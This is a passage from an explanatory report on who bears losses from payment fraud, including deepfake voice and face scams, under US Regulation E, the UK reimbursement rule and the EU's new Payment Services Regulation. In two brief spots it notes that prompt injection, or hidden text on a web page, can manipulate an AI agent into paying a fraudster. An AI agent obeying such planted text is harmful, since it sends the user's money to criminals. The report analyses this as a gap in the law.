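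The bank's more realistic defence is that the customer made the payment or took part in the theft. An EU bank that withholds a refund because it suspects the customer of fraud must currently report its grounds to the authorities, which should discourage casual accusations. *Tukowiecka* helps the customer less if the bank claims only that the customer authorised the payment, because nobody in that case disputed that a thief had made the transfer.

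The new regulation would also require precautions against this kind of theft. When someone activates a banking app remotely, the bank would normally have to notify the customer through different channels and wait four hours before the activation takes effect, although that delay may not help a customer who is asleep. The same delay would apply to a remote increase in a spending limit, and customers could opt out of both.

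If an outside company supplies the face check, the bank might want to recover the refund from that company. Article 58 makes technical suppliers liable, up to the amount of the payment, when they fail to provide services needed for strong customer authentication. It is unclear whether this covers a check that ran as designed but accepted an impostor.

An American customer may have less protection against a cloned voice on the telephone than against a cloned face in an app. The Electronic Fund Transfer Act excludes transfers that begin with a phone call between the consumer and the bank, unless they are part of a plan for periodic or recurring transfers. In *Kashanchi v. Texas Commerce Medical Bank* (1983), a federal appeals court applied this exclusion to a $4,900 transfer from a savings account, even though someone other than the customer had allegedly made the call. If other courts follow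 that decision, Regulation E will not protect a customer when a criminal uses a cloned voice to persuade a bank employee to send money.

### The dispute over wires

Wire transfers are a larger gap in the American rule. The Act excludes transfers made through services that move money between banks and are not designed primarily for consumers. Banks have long read this exclusion to cover a consumer's entire wire transfer, which would leave it to Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code, the state law on commercial transfers.

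Under Article 4A, the customer can bear the loss from an unauthorised payment if the customer and the bank agreed on a commercially reasonable security procedure and the bank followed it in good faith. The customer can still avoid the loss by proving that the thief did not get in through the customer's own people, systems or information. A passed identity check therefore strongly favours the bank under Article 4A, though it proves little under Regulation E. If a thief wires $40,000 from a consumer's account and the consumer reports it the next morning, the consumer would lose at most $50 under Regulation E but could lose all $40,000 under Article 4A.

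New York's attorney general, Letitia James, sued Citibank over its handling of thefts like this. She argues that the exclusion covers the transfer between banks, but not the payment order that takes money out of the consumer's account. In January 2025, Judge J. Paul Oetken let that part of the case go ahead, according to Adams and Reese's *Does Regulation E apply to Consumer Online Wire Transfers?* That September, the federal appeals court for the Second Circuit agreed to hear Citibank's appeal before the case went any further, as Orrick's *Second Circuit to review whether EFTA covers online wire transfers* (2025) reports.

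The judges heard argument on 6 April 2026 and "seemed responsive" to Citibank's case, according to *Citi Tells 2nd Circ. EFTA Exempts Wire Transfers 'End-To-End'* (Perera, 2026). They had not ruled by 4 May, when Cozen O'Connor published *Second Circuit Decision Pending on Whether Reg E Applies* (2026), and they seem not to have ruled since.

The main banking trade associations support Citibank, according to Mayer Brown's *Second Circuit Poised to Rule on What Law Applies* (2025). Citibank's side argues that banks facing these refunds would probably set strict limits on online wires, raise fees or stop offering them (ABA Banking Journal, 2025). Higher fees are plausible and would spread the loss among everyone who sends wires. Withdrawal of the service is less plausible, because European banks still offer online transfers even though they must refund unauthorised ones, with no similar exclusion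 for wires. However, European banks can recover losses from grossly negligent customers, which American banks could not do under Regulation E.

The outcome also affects how far a bank can shift losses to customers by contract. Citibank's *Agreement for Online Funds Transfers* makes the customer responsible for transfers made in their name, "whether or not authorized", as far as the law permits. Regulation E would override that term for any transfer it covers.

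### When the victim presses send

The Polish seller was deceived but kept her right to a refund, because the thief made the transfer. The official commentary on Regulation E reaches the same result when a thief obtains a card or code through fraud. (Regulation E has an exception for people to whom the customer gave access, which matters more for AI agents.)

However, Regulation E provides no refund if customers make the transfer themselves, even if they were deceived into making it. An American deceived like the father could lose all of the $5,000 he transferred. If the caller had used his passcode to take the money, he would lose at most $50, provided he reported it promptly. The EU makes the same distinction today, although the new regulation would add a refund for consumers deceived by someone posing as their bank.

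This distinction gives American banks a strong reason to stop thieves from logging in and a weaker one to stop customers from paying thieves. Better login checks may lead criminals to focus on persuading customers to pay, because that avoids the checks.

Much of the American debate about this has concerned Zelle, a near-instant bank payment network that large banks own through a company called Early Warning Services. Since 2023, banks on the network have refunded some victims of criminals who posed as a bank, a government agency or an existing service provider. These refunds would not seem to cover someone tricked by a criminal posing as their daughter.

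The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the federal agency that enforces Regulation E against large banks, sued Early Warning, JPMorgan Chase, Bank of America and Wells Fargo in December 2024. It alleged that the three banks' customers had lost more than $870 million to fraud on Zelle since 2017. The bureau dropped the case in March 2025, after the change of administration, and cannot bring the same claims again.

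New York's attorney general then brought her own suit against Early Warning in August 2025, accusing it of enabling more than $1 billion in scams. *Early Warning loses bid to toss NY Zelle fraud suit* (Pape, 2026) reports that a state judge refused to dismiss the suit in July 2026. Law360's *New York AG's Zelle Fraud Suit May Proceed, Judge Rules* describes the central accusation as allowing fraud to fester on the platform. The ruling only allows the case to continue. Because the claim is about how Early Warning ran the network, a victory for New York would not in itself entitle customers deceived in future to a refund from their bank.

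Victims who sue their own bank are unlikely to win. Law360's *Citibank Defeats Texas Man's $20M NFT Romance Scam Suit* describes a Texas man who fell for a romance scam on social media. In June 2026, a federal judge dismissed his claim that Citibank had ignored warning signs while scammers took nearly $4 million from his family trusts.

Congress could change which payments qualify for a refund. The Protecting Consumers from Payment Scams Act, which Democrats introduced in 2024, would have extended the refund to consumers tricked into sending money and split the cost between the sending and receiving banks, but it lapsed when that Congress ended in January 2025. The TRAPS Act, a Senate bill from 2025, would create a task force on payment scams but would not change who bears the loss. Any bill that has not become law when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will also lapse.

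## The United Kingdom's rule that banks repay deceived customers

Britain already has a rule much like the one in the lapsed American bill. Since 7 October 2024, its banks have had to refund most consumers tricked by a fraudster into sending a transfer. The sending and receiving banks split the cost equally.

Ordinary law gave these customers almost no claim against their bank, as *Philipp v Barclays Bank* (2023) confirmed. In 2018 a fraudster convinced Fiona Philipp and her husband that they were helping an official investigation and had to move their savings to keep the money safe. She instructed Barclays to send £700,000 to accounts in the United Arab Emirates. She later argued that the bank should have held the payments because it had reason to suspect fraud.

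The Supreme Court disagreed. It held that a bank must promptly carry out a customer's clear instruction, whether or not the payment is wise. A bank must stop and check if the instruction comes from someone acting for the customer, such as a company director, whom it has reason to suspect of stealing. But Philipp had given the instruction herself. The Court left her only a narrower argument, that Barclays had been too slow in trying to recall the money.

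The judges thought Parliament and regulators should decide whether banks ought to refund such victims. Two weeks before the judgment, Parliament had passed an Act requiring the Payment Systems Regulator (PSR) to make reimbursement compulsory for Faster Payments. The new rule would not have helped Philipp, because her money went abroad.

Until the rule took effect, a victim's chance of a refund depended heavily on which bank they used. From 2019, many large banks followed a voluntary code under which the sending bank refunded deceived customers, unless an exception applied. In 2023 those banks refunded 68 per cent of their customers' losses, while other firms refunded 17 per cent, excluding TSB, which had its own refund guarantee. These figures come from Frontier Economics' *Independent evaluation of APP scam policies* (2026), which the PSR commissioned. The receiving bank generally paid nothing,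 even though it held the account the thief used.

### What the rule requires

The rule protects individuals, businesses with fewer than ten staff and a small turnover or balance sheet, and charities with an annual income below £1 million. It covers Faster Payments transfers between British accounts. The Bank of England has a similar rule for CHAPS, the system for large same-day transfers.

The rule does not cover payments abroad, payments to cryptocurrency exchanges, payments for unlawful purposes, or civil disputes, such as a quarrel with a real builder over bad work. It also excludes transfers between a customer's own accounts, unless someone else controlled the second account. But it does cover frauds in which the victim first moves money to their own account at another provider and then sends it to the thief.

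The customer claims from the sending bank, which has two hours to notify the receiving bank and five business days to pay. It can pause the five-day period while it waits for information, but must close the claim by the end of the 35th business day. It may deduct an excess of up to £100, and it doesn't have to refund more than £85,000 per claim. The receiving bank then pays the sending bank half of the refund.

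The sending bank can refuse a refund if it proves that the customer was grossly negligent in at least one of these ways:

- ignoring a clear warning that the payment was probably a scam
- failing to report the scam promptly, or reporting it more than 13 months after the last payment
- failing to answer the bank's reasonable questions about the claim
- refusing to report the scam to the police or let the bank do so.

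The bank cannot use these grounds, or deduct the excess, if the customer was vulnerable in a way that materially affected their ability to protect themselves. The PSR defines a vulnerable customer as someone whose personal circumstances make them especially susceptible to harm.

### A £20,000 call from a cloned daughter

Suppose the father who hears his daughter's cloned voice sends £20,000 over Faster Payments to an account at another British bank. His app shows a general notice about scams before he confirms. That evening he reaches his real daughter and reports the fraud.

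His bank alerts the receiving bank within two hours, in case some of the money is still there. In the rule's first year, sending banks recovered 16 per cent of the value of reimbursable claims, and nothing in nearly three quarters of cases. If the whole £20,000 has gone, the father should still receive £19,900 within five business days, and the two banks lose £9,950 each. If his bank waives the £100 excess, he should receive the full £20,000.

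The bank's best reason for refusing to repay him would be that he ignored a warning, but he could hardly learn from a general notice that this particular payment was likely to be a scam. The bank would have a better case if its fraud team had held the payment, phoned him, explained that criminals clone relatives' voices and asked him to ring his daughter first. Even then, it would have to show that he was grossly negligent and hadn't just panicked.

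Failing to recognise a fake voice or to ring back is not one of the grounds for refusal. The father therefore does not have to prove that the voice was a deepfake, and he would get the same refund if the caller had been a good human mimic.

Small changes to the facts can change the result:

| If instead | What he can claim under this rule |
|---|---|
| He sends £120,000 | No more than £85,000 |
| He sends the money to an account abroad | Nothing |
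| He sends it to a cryptocurrency exchange | Nothing |
| He was vulnerable in a way that mattered | £20,000, with no excess |
| The caller gets his passcode and makes the transfer | Nothing, but the law on unauthorised payments should give him a refund |

Some of these outcomes also depend on which bank he uses. Frontier Economics found that banks classed customers as vulnerable in anywhere from 2 to 38 per cent of claims. Some banks voluntarily refunded nearly all losses above £85,000, while others refunded none.

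The rule does not protect companies as large as Arup, but a firm with eight staff could qualify if an AI impersonation of a supplier deceived it. The rule also does not cover an AI agent that books the wrong flights, because no fraudster is involved. Prompt injection is harder to classify. *AI is Becoming a Fraud Intermediary. Are Payment Rules Ready?*, a commentary from the London security think tank RUSI, points out that the rule does not specify what happens when a fraudster deceives software.

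### Whether the rule reduced fraud

The rule applied to every bank at once, so Frontier Economics had no control group and could only compare the market before and after. The PSR used its legal powers to get monthly data from 23 payment providers, which handle about 95 per cent of Faster Payments. Frontier compared April to December 2023 with the rule's first year, October 2024 to September 2025. It excluded the nine months between them because the PSR had published the final rules in December 2023 and banks might already have been preparing.

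Victims often take months to report a scam, so losses in recent months can look lower than they were. Frontier therefore dated each scam by when the payment happened and counted only losses that victims reported within six months. This captured 80 per cent of the reported losses from the 2023 period. Frontier also adjusted for a yearly summer peak in losses.

On this measure, scammers took about 21 per cent less over Faster Payments after the rule began, a fall of £73 million a year. Losses fell further as a share of all money sent, from £181 to £116 per million pounds. Frontier estimates about 34,800 fewer cases a year. However, the number of scam payments rose again in the spring and summer of 2025, mainly because of low-value scams such as fake sales.

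The PSR announced that these falls were "due to the policy". Frontier concluded more cautiously that the rule was a key driver of the fall and at least partly responsible for it. Its best evidence is that fraud fell most at the firms that had the most to lose. The five firms with the highest rates of incoming fraud before the rule cut those rates by between 52 and 94 per cent. Among the five with the lowest rates, the largest cut was 23 per cent, and some made no progress.

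Interviews with firms are consistent with this. One firm that had not followed the voluntary code said the prospect of paying refunds had led its chief executive to review its fraud controls. It then bought new machine-learning models, began holding risky payments and monitored incoming money more closely. Firms that had followed the code were more likely to say the rule had sped up existing plans.

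There are other explanations for at least some of the fall. A firm with an unusually bad 2023 would probably have improved anyway, especially a small one, where a few large scams can move the rate a lot. Losses were also falling before any bank had to pay under the rule. Scammers took £145 million in the first half of 2024, 18 per cent less than a year earlier, according to Plenitude Consulting's *Final APP scam performance data released by PSR*. Banks may have been preparing for the rule, or the trend may have had nothing to do with it. On 30 October 2024, three weeks after the rule began, a new law gave banks more time to hold suspicious payments, so comparing losses before and after cannot separate the effects of the two changes.

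Fraud may also have moved to payments that the rule doesn't cover. After several stable years, losses from international APP scams on personal accounts rose from £21 million in 2023 to £60 million in 2025. Scam payments to cryptocurrency exchanges rose from about £59 million to £153 million, although that growth began in 2023 and Frontier's main figures already include many of these payments. But cheaper AI tools might have increased fraud without the rule, in which case the rule prevented more than £73 million a year.

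The rule probably reduced fraud in its first year, but the evidence can't show by how much. The 21 per cent figure is a good estimate of the change in the fraud Frontier measured, but a much less certain estimate of the rule's effect.

Unlike the data showing a fall, UK Finance's figures show APP fraud rising in 2025, by 19 per cent according to PYMNTS's *UK APP Fraud Jumps 19% as Scammers Abuse Online Platforms*. But UK Finance counts losses when a bank closes the claim, and victims may take an average of 18 months to report investment scams, so many of the investment losses in the 2025 figures probably date from before the rule. When Frontier counted by claim date and left out investment scams, its data broadly matched UK Finance's.

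That explanation is weaker for 2026. UK Finance recorded 138,345 cases in the first half of the year, 25 per cent more than a year earlier, according to Business Quarter. About 69 per cent were purchase scams, in which the goods never arrive, and victims usually notice these within weeks. The figures include payments outside the rule, but payments within it appear to be growing too. Banks refunded £72.6 million in the first quarter, the most in any quarter so far and about 23 per cent above the average of the previous three, according to the PSR (2026). The early fall in fraud may therefore not have lasted.

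### Whether customers became careless

Frontier found no evidence that the rule had created the moral hazard among customers that some critics predicted. Banks rejected about 3 per cent of claims by value because the customer had not been cautious enough, and 0.5 per cent because the customer had invented the scam. According to the PSR's later figures, banks rejected about 1,700 claims, or 2 per cent, for lack of caution in the first quarter of 2026, and the rates in the last two quarters were the lowest since the rule began.

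However, rejected claims are a poor measure of how careful people are. A bank must prove gross negligence to reject a claim, so customers who have become slightly less careful do not appear in the figures. Banks told Frontier that the standard was hard to use even when they thought a customer had been careless. A few also suspected that invented claims had increased, but could not prove it.

Most customers also had little reason to change their behaviour. In a January 2025 survey, only 24 per cent of consumers knew about the rule. Many of those who did know already banked with a firm that refunded most losses under the voluntary code. The first year therefore gives some evidence against a large and immediate rise in carelessness, but little evidence about what would happen if everyone knew about the refund.

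### Why the refund rate is 65, 88 or 97 per cent

All three figures describe the same rule, but they divide the refunds by different totals.

| Refund rate | Share of what | Main exclusions |
|---|---|---|
| 65% | All confirmed scam losses over Faster Payments | Few, since most banks include cryptocurrency payments and rejected claims |
| 88% | Losses in claims that banks accepted as reimbursable | Claims that banks rejected |
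| 97% | Claims "in-scope of the policy" | Probably also the excess and losses above £85,000 |

Frontier's figure of 65 per cent is the best of the three for comparison with the past, because the same calculation gives 54 per cent for the period before the rule. It is also the closest to a victim's prospects before the bank has assessed the claim.

The 88 per cent reimbursement rate comes from the PSR's dashboard, which covers the 18 months to 31 March 2026. Banks refunded £316 million in that time. Customers made about 438,300 claims, but the rate is based only on the 301,500 that banks accepted as reimbursable, so wrongly rejecting a claim does not lower it.

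The PSR's announcement does not include a formula for the 97 per cent figure, which probably leaves out money that the rule does not require banks to pay. The dashboard shows a gap of about £43 million between losses in accepted claims and refunds. A £100 excess on every accepted claim would account for £30 million of that. Losses above the limit could account for up to £18 million more, since Frontier found that the limit covers over 95 per cent of reimbursable losses by value. The excess and the limit could explain most of the gap, even though some banks waive the excess or pay above the limit.

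Refund rates also vary widely between banks. Frontier calculated rates from 21 to 94 per cent of all confirmed losses. Every firm that had followed the old voluntary code refunded at least 48 per cent, while the others refunded 45 per cent or less. Some of the variation comes from how firms record claims and how many of their customers' losses fall outside the rule. But banks also judge customers differently, and one rejected more than a quarter of its claims because customers had not been cautious enough, while others never rejected a claim for that reason.

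### Costs, blocked payments and platforms

When the PSR proposed the rule, UK Finance (2022) objected that it could not work without affecting competition and innovation. The worry was greatest for small firms, which could struggle to pay a few large claims. The PSR responded only weeks before the rule took effect, when its *CP24/11 APP scams reimbursement maximum level* (2024) proposed a lower limit on reimbursement.

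Most firms have so far managed the cost of refunds. Total refunds across the market did not change, because banks refunded a larger share of a smaller amount of fraud. For most firms in Frontier's sample, the annual cost of refunds fell or rose by less than 0.5 per cent of revenue. Three firms had larger increases, one of them equal to 2.6 per cent of its revenue. Frontier found no clear evidence that the rule had driven firms out of the market or discouraged new ones, although one year is a short time to see either.

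A heavier burden on some small firms is also partly intended. Before the rule, the share of incoming money that came from scams was 25 to 40 times as high at the firms with the highest shares as at those with the lowest. Many of the firms with the highest shares were outside the voluntary code. Other banks' customers had been bearing the cost of those firms' weak checks on money mules.

Firms also spent an estimated £44 to £56 million a year on fraud prevention, claims handling and reporting. Frontier subtracts this from the £73 million fall in fraud to get a net benefit of £17 to £29 million a year. The calculation leaves out higher refunds because they are transfers from firms to customers.

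The result is sensitive to its assumptions. Frontier adds £18 million for a likely fall in scams that victims had not yet reported. If the rule also caused all the growth in international scams, the estimate falls by £39 million, to between a loss of £4 million and a gain of £8 million. Frontier still thinks the rule probably has a net benefit, because fraud would otherwise have grown and victims suffer distress that a refund does not remove.

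Neither range includes the cost of delaying or blocking genuine payments, which the PSR had predicted would be £6 to £25 million a year. Frontier found that banks had added checks mainly to riskier payments, such as those going abroad or to cryptocurrency exchanges. Use of Faster Payments kept growing, which suggests the checks have not put people off the system. But this does not show how many genuine payments banks held or refused, or how much the delays cost payers.

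The objection with the most support is that the companies through which scammers reach victims pay nothing. Frontier cites PSR data showing that about 61 per cent of fraud by value originates from online platforms, calls and texts, which is close to UK Finance's figure. In the father's case, the telecom company and the voice-cloning company lose nothing, and the rule gives the banks no way to recover money from either.

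UK Finance accepts that the rule has improved outcomes for victims but says reimbursement is not stopping the fraud. It wants the communications regulator, Ofcom, to place the toughest duties on the largest platforms. The PSR also wants much more from technology and telecom companies, but it regulates payment systems and cannot make those companies contribute to refunds. Frontier was not asked to test whether a rule that charged them would have worked better.

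### Changes under consideration

In its *APP scams policy roadmap* (2026), the PSR promised a formal consultation in December 2026 and a decision in May 2027, with any changes taking effect within six months of the decision. It does not appear to have published the consultation by 5 December.

The PSR plans to propose changes to the treatment of claims that banks cannot resolve within 35 business days and of "returns from investment", presumably money that a fraudster pays back to make a fake investment look real. It will also consider clearer guidance on customer caution, civil disputes and transfers between a customer's own accounts. Guidance could narrow the differences between banks, especially if it explains what kind of warning a customer must not ignore.

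The 13-month reporting limit could matter more for AI fraud, because investment fraud accounts for most of the AI-related losses in the FBI's figures and its victims may be slow to report it. In 594 cases handled by Refundee, a firm that represents fraud victims, investment scams took an average of 18 months to report. Those cases may not be typical, but if they are, many victims will miss the deadline. The PSR said it would discuss the limit and some types of investment scam with banks and consumer groups over the summer, but it did not commit to a change. Many AI-related investment scams also end in a cryptocurrency payment, which the British rule excludes anyway. The rule therefore protects the father who is deceived by a clone of his daughter's voice much better than someone who trusts a deepfaked celebrity's investment advice.

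For platforms, the PSR is relying on publicity. It plans to name the platforms and services that fraudsters used most in 2024 and 2025, and to consult on collecting this data every year. Its experience with banks suggests this may not achieve much. Since 2023 it has published how much fraud passes through each large bank and how much each refunds. Frontier found that banks used the figures mainly to compare themselves with rivals, and saw no clear sign that customers left the worst performers.

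## The European Union's refund for fake bank calls and its claim against platforms

The European Union's new Payment Services Regulation will provide a narrower refund than Britain's rule, requiring banks to repay deceived consumers mainly when the fraudster posed as the consumer's own bank. Unlike the British rule, it will also let banks recover some refunds from the online platforms and web hosts that stored the fraudulent material.

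### What Article 59 requires

Article 59 of the text that the Council of the European Union circulated in April 2026 provides for a refund when a third party poses as a consumer's payment provider, uses "communication channels attributed to" that provider, and so manipulates the consumer into authorising a payment. The consumer must notify the provider without undue delay after discovering the fraud, and no later than 18 months after the payment. They must also report the fraud to the police.

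Once the bank receives the notice and the police report, it has 15 business days to refund the full amount or explain its refusal and say where the consumer can complain. This is slower than Britain's five business days, but the refund has no excess or upper limit. The consumer's bank bears the whole cost unless it can show that another payment provider was responsible, whereas British banks split every refund equally.

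The bank can refuse the refund if it has objectively justified reasons to suspect the consumer of fraud or gross negligence. If the consumer challenges the refusal, the bank must prove the fraud or gross negligence. Many people will not challenge it, so some consumers will probably lose their refund because of a suspicion the bank never had to prove.

As with unauthorised payments, the bank must first ask the consumer what happened and can't treat silence as proof. It also can't expect evidence that people don't usually have, such as a recording of the call.

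The regulation's recitals, which explain its articles but do not bind courts in the same way, list facts that help decide whether a consumer was grossly negligent. These include how new and complex the fraud was, whether the consumer had fallen for the same type before, and whether they ignored a specific warning from the bank. A cloned voice should help the consumer show that the fraud was new and complex, though less each year as cloning becomes familiar.

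### Four deepfakes

Suppose each of these deepfakes persuades a consumer to send €8,000, and the consumer promptly tells the bank and the police.

| Deepfake | Refund under Article 59? |
|---|---|
| A cloned bank adviser calls, and the phone displays the bank's number | Yes, unless the consumer was grossly negligent |
| The same cloned adviser calls from an unknown number | Unclear, but probably not |
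| A cloned daughter asks for bail money | No |
| A cloned celebrity recommends a fake investment | No |

In the first case, the consumer's right to a refund depends on the number the call came from, so it would be the same if a human impostor had called from that number.

The second case depends on what it means for a channel to be "attributed to" the bank. The recitals give the bank's email address, telephone number, website and mobile app as examples. An unknown number is none of these, and a voice may not be a channel. The recitals also cover fake websites and apps that mirror the real ones, and the consumer could argue that any convincing copy should therefore be enough. But they mention copies only of websites and apps, which suggests that lawmakers did not mean to include every convincing phone call. The consumer's position would improve if the caller also sent them to a copy of the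 bank's website.

The regulation requires telecom companies to take measures against forged caller numbers. If those measures work, more fraudsters will have to call from ordinary numbers and rely on a familiar voice or a good story, and under this reading their victims may lose the refund.

Article 59 gives nothing to the father who hears his daughter's cloned voice or the investor who trusts the fake celebrity, because nobody posed as their bank. The Portugal Brief says the same exclusion applies when strangers pose as relatives on WhatsApp. It adds that Portuguese police have seen the account takeovers behind such scams nearly triple since September 2026.

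Article 59 misses most of what deceived payers lose, judging by British and American figures, though the EU's may differ. In Britain, scammers posing as the police or a bank accounted for less than 10 per cent of authorised push payment losses in 2025, and Article 59 would exclude the police part. In the FBI's figures, investment fraud accounts for about 71 per cent of AI-related losses.

Article 59 also protects only consumers, so a company cannot use it when a clerk obeys an AI impersonation of the finance director. Like the British rule, it is poorly suited to AI agents, because hidden text on a web page manipulates the agent and not the consumer.

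### Why lawmakers drew the line at the bank's own name

Recital 79 says fraudsters have blurred the difference between authorised and unauthorised payments, so the law can no longer limit refunds to unauthorised ones. But it rules out refunding every fraud, which it says would be disproportionate and "financially very costly" for payment providers, and might make customers less vigilant. According to a blog post by the company Binar, Parliament tried to include impersonation of other bodies, such as the police and tax authorities, but the final text left this out.

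Britain's experience weakens the argument about cost but does not refute it. Total refunds there did not rise after reimbursement became compulsory, though British banks had already been refunding more than half of losses. The same rule would cost banks more where they refund less today.

The British evidence on vigilance is also reassuring but limited, because few customers knew about their new right to a refund. Moral hazard doesn't explain why the EU refunds losses from fake bank calls but not from fake calls by a relative, such as a daughter, since the promise of a refund could make people careless about either.

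A better explanation is that a bank has some control over who can imitate its website, email address and phone number, but none over who can imitate a customer's daughter. Article 59 requires the bank to have "robust technical safeguards" against imitation of its own channels. Under the economic theory of the least-cost avoider, the bank should therefore bear more of the loss when a fraudster imitates the bank than when one imitates the daughter.

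One weakness of this explanation is that banks only partly control forged phone numbers, because telecom networks carry them. Another is that a bank can also prevent fraud by noticing a suspicious payment, whether the caller imitated a bank adviser or the customer's daughter. Britain's wider refund relies on banks' ability to notice such payments.

Article 107 allows member states and banks to offer more generous refunds for the authorised transfers "referred to in Articles 57 and 59". A country could presumably waive the police report requirement. It is less clear that it could extend refunds to transfers prompted by an AI imitation of a relative, because Article 59 does not refer to those transfers.

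### Refunds that depend on a bank's mistake

The father may have other routes to a refund, which depend on what a bank did wrong rather than on whom the fraudster imitated. They protect any "payer", which seems to include companies. Three of them, in Articles 65, 69 and 83, excuse the bank only if the payer acted fraudulently, so even a grossly negligent payer could use them.

Article 83 requires the sending bank to check each payment for signs of fraud before executing it, and the receiving bank to do so before releasing the money. The father's bank must refund him if it can't give him evidence that both banks did this. It can then recover the money from the receiving bank if that bank was at fault.

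This is less generous than it sounds, because the article requires only that the bank carry out a check, not that the check catch the fraud. Banks with automated monitoring will usually have a record of one. The father might still argue that the check was inadequate, because the article lists the minimum factors it must cover, including the amount and "known fraud scenarios". A bank whose system took no account of fake calls from distressed relatives could struggle to show that it had done the required monitoring.

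**Ignored suspicions.** Under Article 65, the sending bank must suspend a payment if it has objectively justified reasons to suspect fraud. If it doesn't, the payer bears none of the loss. The bank has to prove that it complied, and the record it uses to avoid liability under Article 83 may count against it here.

Suppose the father sends €20,000 to a new payee, and his bank's software flags the payment as very likely to be a relative-in-distress scam. If the bank sends the money anyway, he should get it back. He should not get a refund if the software didn't flag the payment and the bank had no other reason for suspicion. The EU text keeps the principle of the British *Philipp* judgment as its general rule, but requires the bank to stop a payment when it has good grounds to suspect fraud.

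After suspending an ordinary transfer, the bank must explain the risk to the payer and ask for any information it needs. This duty does not apply to instant transfers, which must arrive within ten seconds, so the bank has to decide from its own data. Under Article 65, a payment is not suspicious merely because it is unusual. Without this rule, banks could protect themselves by stopping every large payment to a stranger.

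Article 65 is probably the most valuable of these routes for victims of deepfakes, but its outcome is the hardest to predict. A court would have to decide how high a fraud score must be to count as a justified reason for suspicion. It would also need to see the score, which the victim has no way of knowing.

Under Article 69, the receiving bank may return money if it has good reason to suspect fraud, and must do so if the reasons are "clear and incontrovertible". If it releases the money despite such reasons, the payer bears no loss.

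The recitals describe this threshold as strong, consistent and undisputed evidence with no plausible alternative explanation. An account opened last week that has since received transfers from six strangers might belong to a money mule, but it might also belong to someone selling concert tickets. Lawmakers set the threshold high because they feared that banks would otherwise turn away customers who looked risky. The receiving bank has to prove that it complied, which helps the father because he can't see its records, but few cases are likely to qualify.

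The article does not specify which bank pays him. Article 78, which lets one payment provider recover refunds from another, does not list refunds under Articles 65 and 69. If the father's own bank pays first, it may have to rely on a contract or national law to recover the money from the receiving bank.

Before a transfer, the sending bank must tell the payer whether the payee's name matches the account. Under Article 57, if a bank does not carry out this check properly and the money goes to the wrong recipient as a result, the sending bank must refund it. If the receiving bank caused the failure, it must compensate the sending bank.

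The check works best against a fake bank adviser who asks the customer to move savings to a "safe" account supposedly in the customer's name, because the mule's name will not match. It works less well when the fraudster can give the mule's real name, for example by introducing the mule as the lawyer of the customer's daughter. If the bank correctly reports a mismatch and the customer pays anyway, the customer gets no refund under Article 57.

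The four-hour delay on raised spending limits should also slow the victim down. The delay applies to opting out of it too, so a fraudster can't simply talk someone through opting out on the same call. If the father had a daily limit of €2,000, he could still lose that much at once, but he would have four hours to reach his real daughter before he could send the rest.

### When a platform must compensate the bank

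Article 78(1a) gives banks their claim against hosting services, which store material for other people and include social networks, marketplaces and companies that host websites. The claim builds on the Digital Services Act, the EU's main law on online content. Under that Act, a host is not liable for illegal material if it doesn't know about the material or acts quickly to remove it after finding out.

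To recover from a host, the bank must therefore establish that:

- the host stored illegal content
- it knew of the content, or of facts that made the illegality apparent, and did not remove it quickly
- the content gave rise to the payment
- the bank lost money or paid a refund under Article 56, for an unauthorised payment, or Article 59.

Suppose a web host stores a copy of a bank's website. Over a weekend, three customers enter their login details and thieves take €6,000 from each. The bank refunds them and reports the page on Monday morning. The host leaves it up for two weeks, during which another ten customers lose €6,000 each. If a court decides that the host should have removed the page before any of those ten lost money, the bank can recover €60,000 from the host. The bank still bears the first €18,000, because the host did not yet know about the page.

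The regulation requires banks to report fraudulent content to the host when a payment fraud starts there. The claim also gives banks a financial reason to report it quickly, since a report is the simplest way to prove that the host knew about the content. It gives platforms a reason to respond quickly, but little reason to look for fraud that nobody has reported. If fraudsters copy the page to another address, the bank will probably have to report that copy too.

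The article does not reduce the bank's claim if the bank's own controls were weak. A bank that expects to recover everything from a platform has less reason to stop payments linked to a page it has already reported. That effect should be modest, because the bank must pay first and may then have to go to court.

### Refunds the claim does not reach

Article 78(1a) covers only refunds under Articles 56 and 59. If the father's bank repays him because it missed a transaction check or ignored a fraud warning, it can't recover the money from a platform under this article. The same is probably true of voluntary refunds and extra refunds required by national law.

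Article 78(1a) also fits the fake bank call poorly, although that call is the standard case for Article 59. A telecom company carries a call without storing it, so the company is not a host. The recitals also treat messaging and calling services separately from hosting. Telecom companies must take measures to detect and prevent impersonation fraud on their networks, but Article 78(1a) does not make them reimburse banks when those measures fail. A bank could have a claim if the caller sent the customer to a fake website that the host had refused to remove. The claim does not cover the company that supplied the voice-cloning tool, unless that company also stored the fraudulent content.

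The fake celebrity case shows the largest gap. Of the four deepfakes, it depends most on a platform, which may have earned money from the advertisement. But Article 59 gives the investor no refund, so the bank usually has nothing to recover from the platform. Article 78(1a) compensates only payment providers, so the investor would need some other law to sue the platform, even if it had ignored fifty reports about the video.

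For this kind of fraud, the regulation relies on prevention. Under Article 59b, very large platforms and search engines must ask anyone advertising a regulated financial service for proof of authorisation, make best efforts to check it, and refuse the advertisement if they don't receive the proof. This could stop many fake investment advertisements, but not a deepfake posted as an ordinary video or an advertisement that leads to a private chat before anyone mentions investing.

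The technology industry objects that the Digital Services Act already sets out when hosts are liable throughout the EU. It argues that a separate liability for payment fraud undermines those rules and pushes platforms towards monitoring everything their users post. The European Parliament says in *Payment services deal* that liability for content that platforms know about and fail to remove "builds on and adds to" the Act's protection.

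Parliament has the better legal argument. A host can face the claim only after losing the Act's immunity, and it owes nothing if it removes reported fraud quickly, so the article does not require general monitoring. The industry's concern about incentives has more merit. A host could owe tens of thousands of euros for wrongly leaving a page up but usually loses very little by wrongly removing one, so hosts will tend to remove whatever a bank reports. This is less of a problem for copies of bank websites, which the real bank can easily identify, than it would be if the claim extended to investment advice or celebrity videos.

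### When the rules will apply

Parliament and the Council reached their deal in November 2025. Parliament's economic committee approved the regulation on 5 May 2026 by 50 votes to 2, with 2 abstentions, according to Agence Europe's *MEPs in committee approve European Parliament/EU Council agreement on payment services reform* (2026).

The better-supported date for the Council's adoption of its position is 29 October, which Berryman took from the Council's voting results. The Portugal Brief gives 5 November. The committee approved the text again on 1 December, and Parliament has listed the final vote for 14 December.

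The regulation enters into force 20 days after publication, and most of it applies 21 months later. If publication follows soon after the vote, banks will have to pay Article 59 refunds from about autumn 2028. Articles 50 and 57, on the name check, apply after 27 months, in about spring 2029. Euro-area banks have already had to offer the check for euro transfers since October 2025.

Banks will have to report how many refunds they pay and refuse, and why. EU authorities will publish the totals every year, and these figures should show how often banks allege gross negligence. The Commission must review the claim against platforms within five years of the regulation's entry into force. It must review the scope of the Article 59 refund within seven years, which would be by about 2034.

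## Singapore's and Australia's duties on banks, telecoms and platforms

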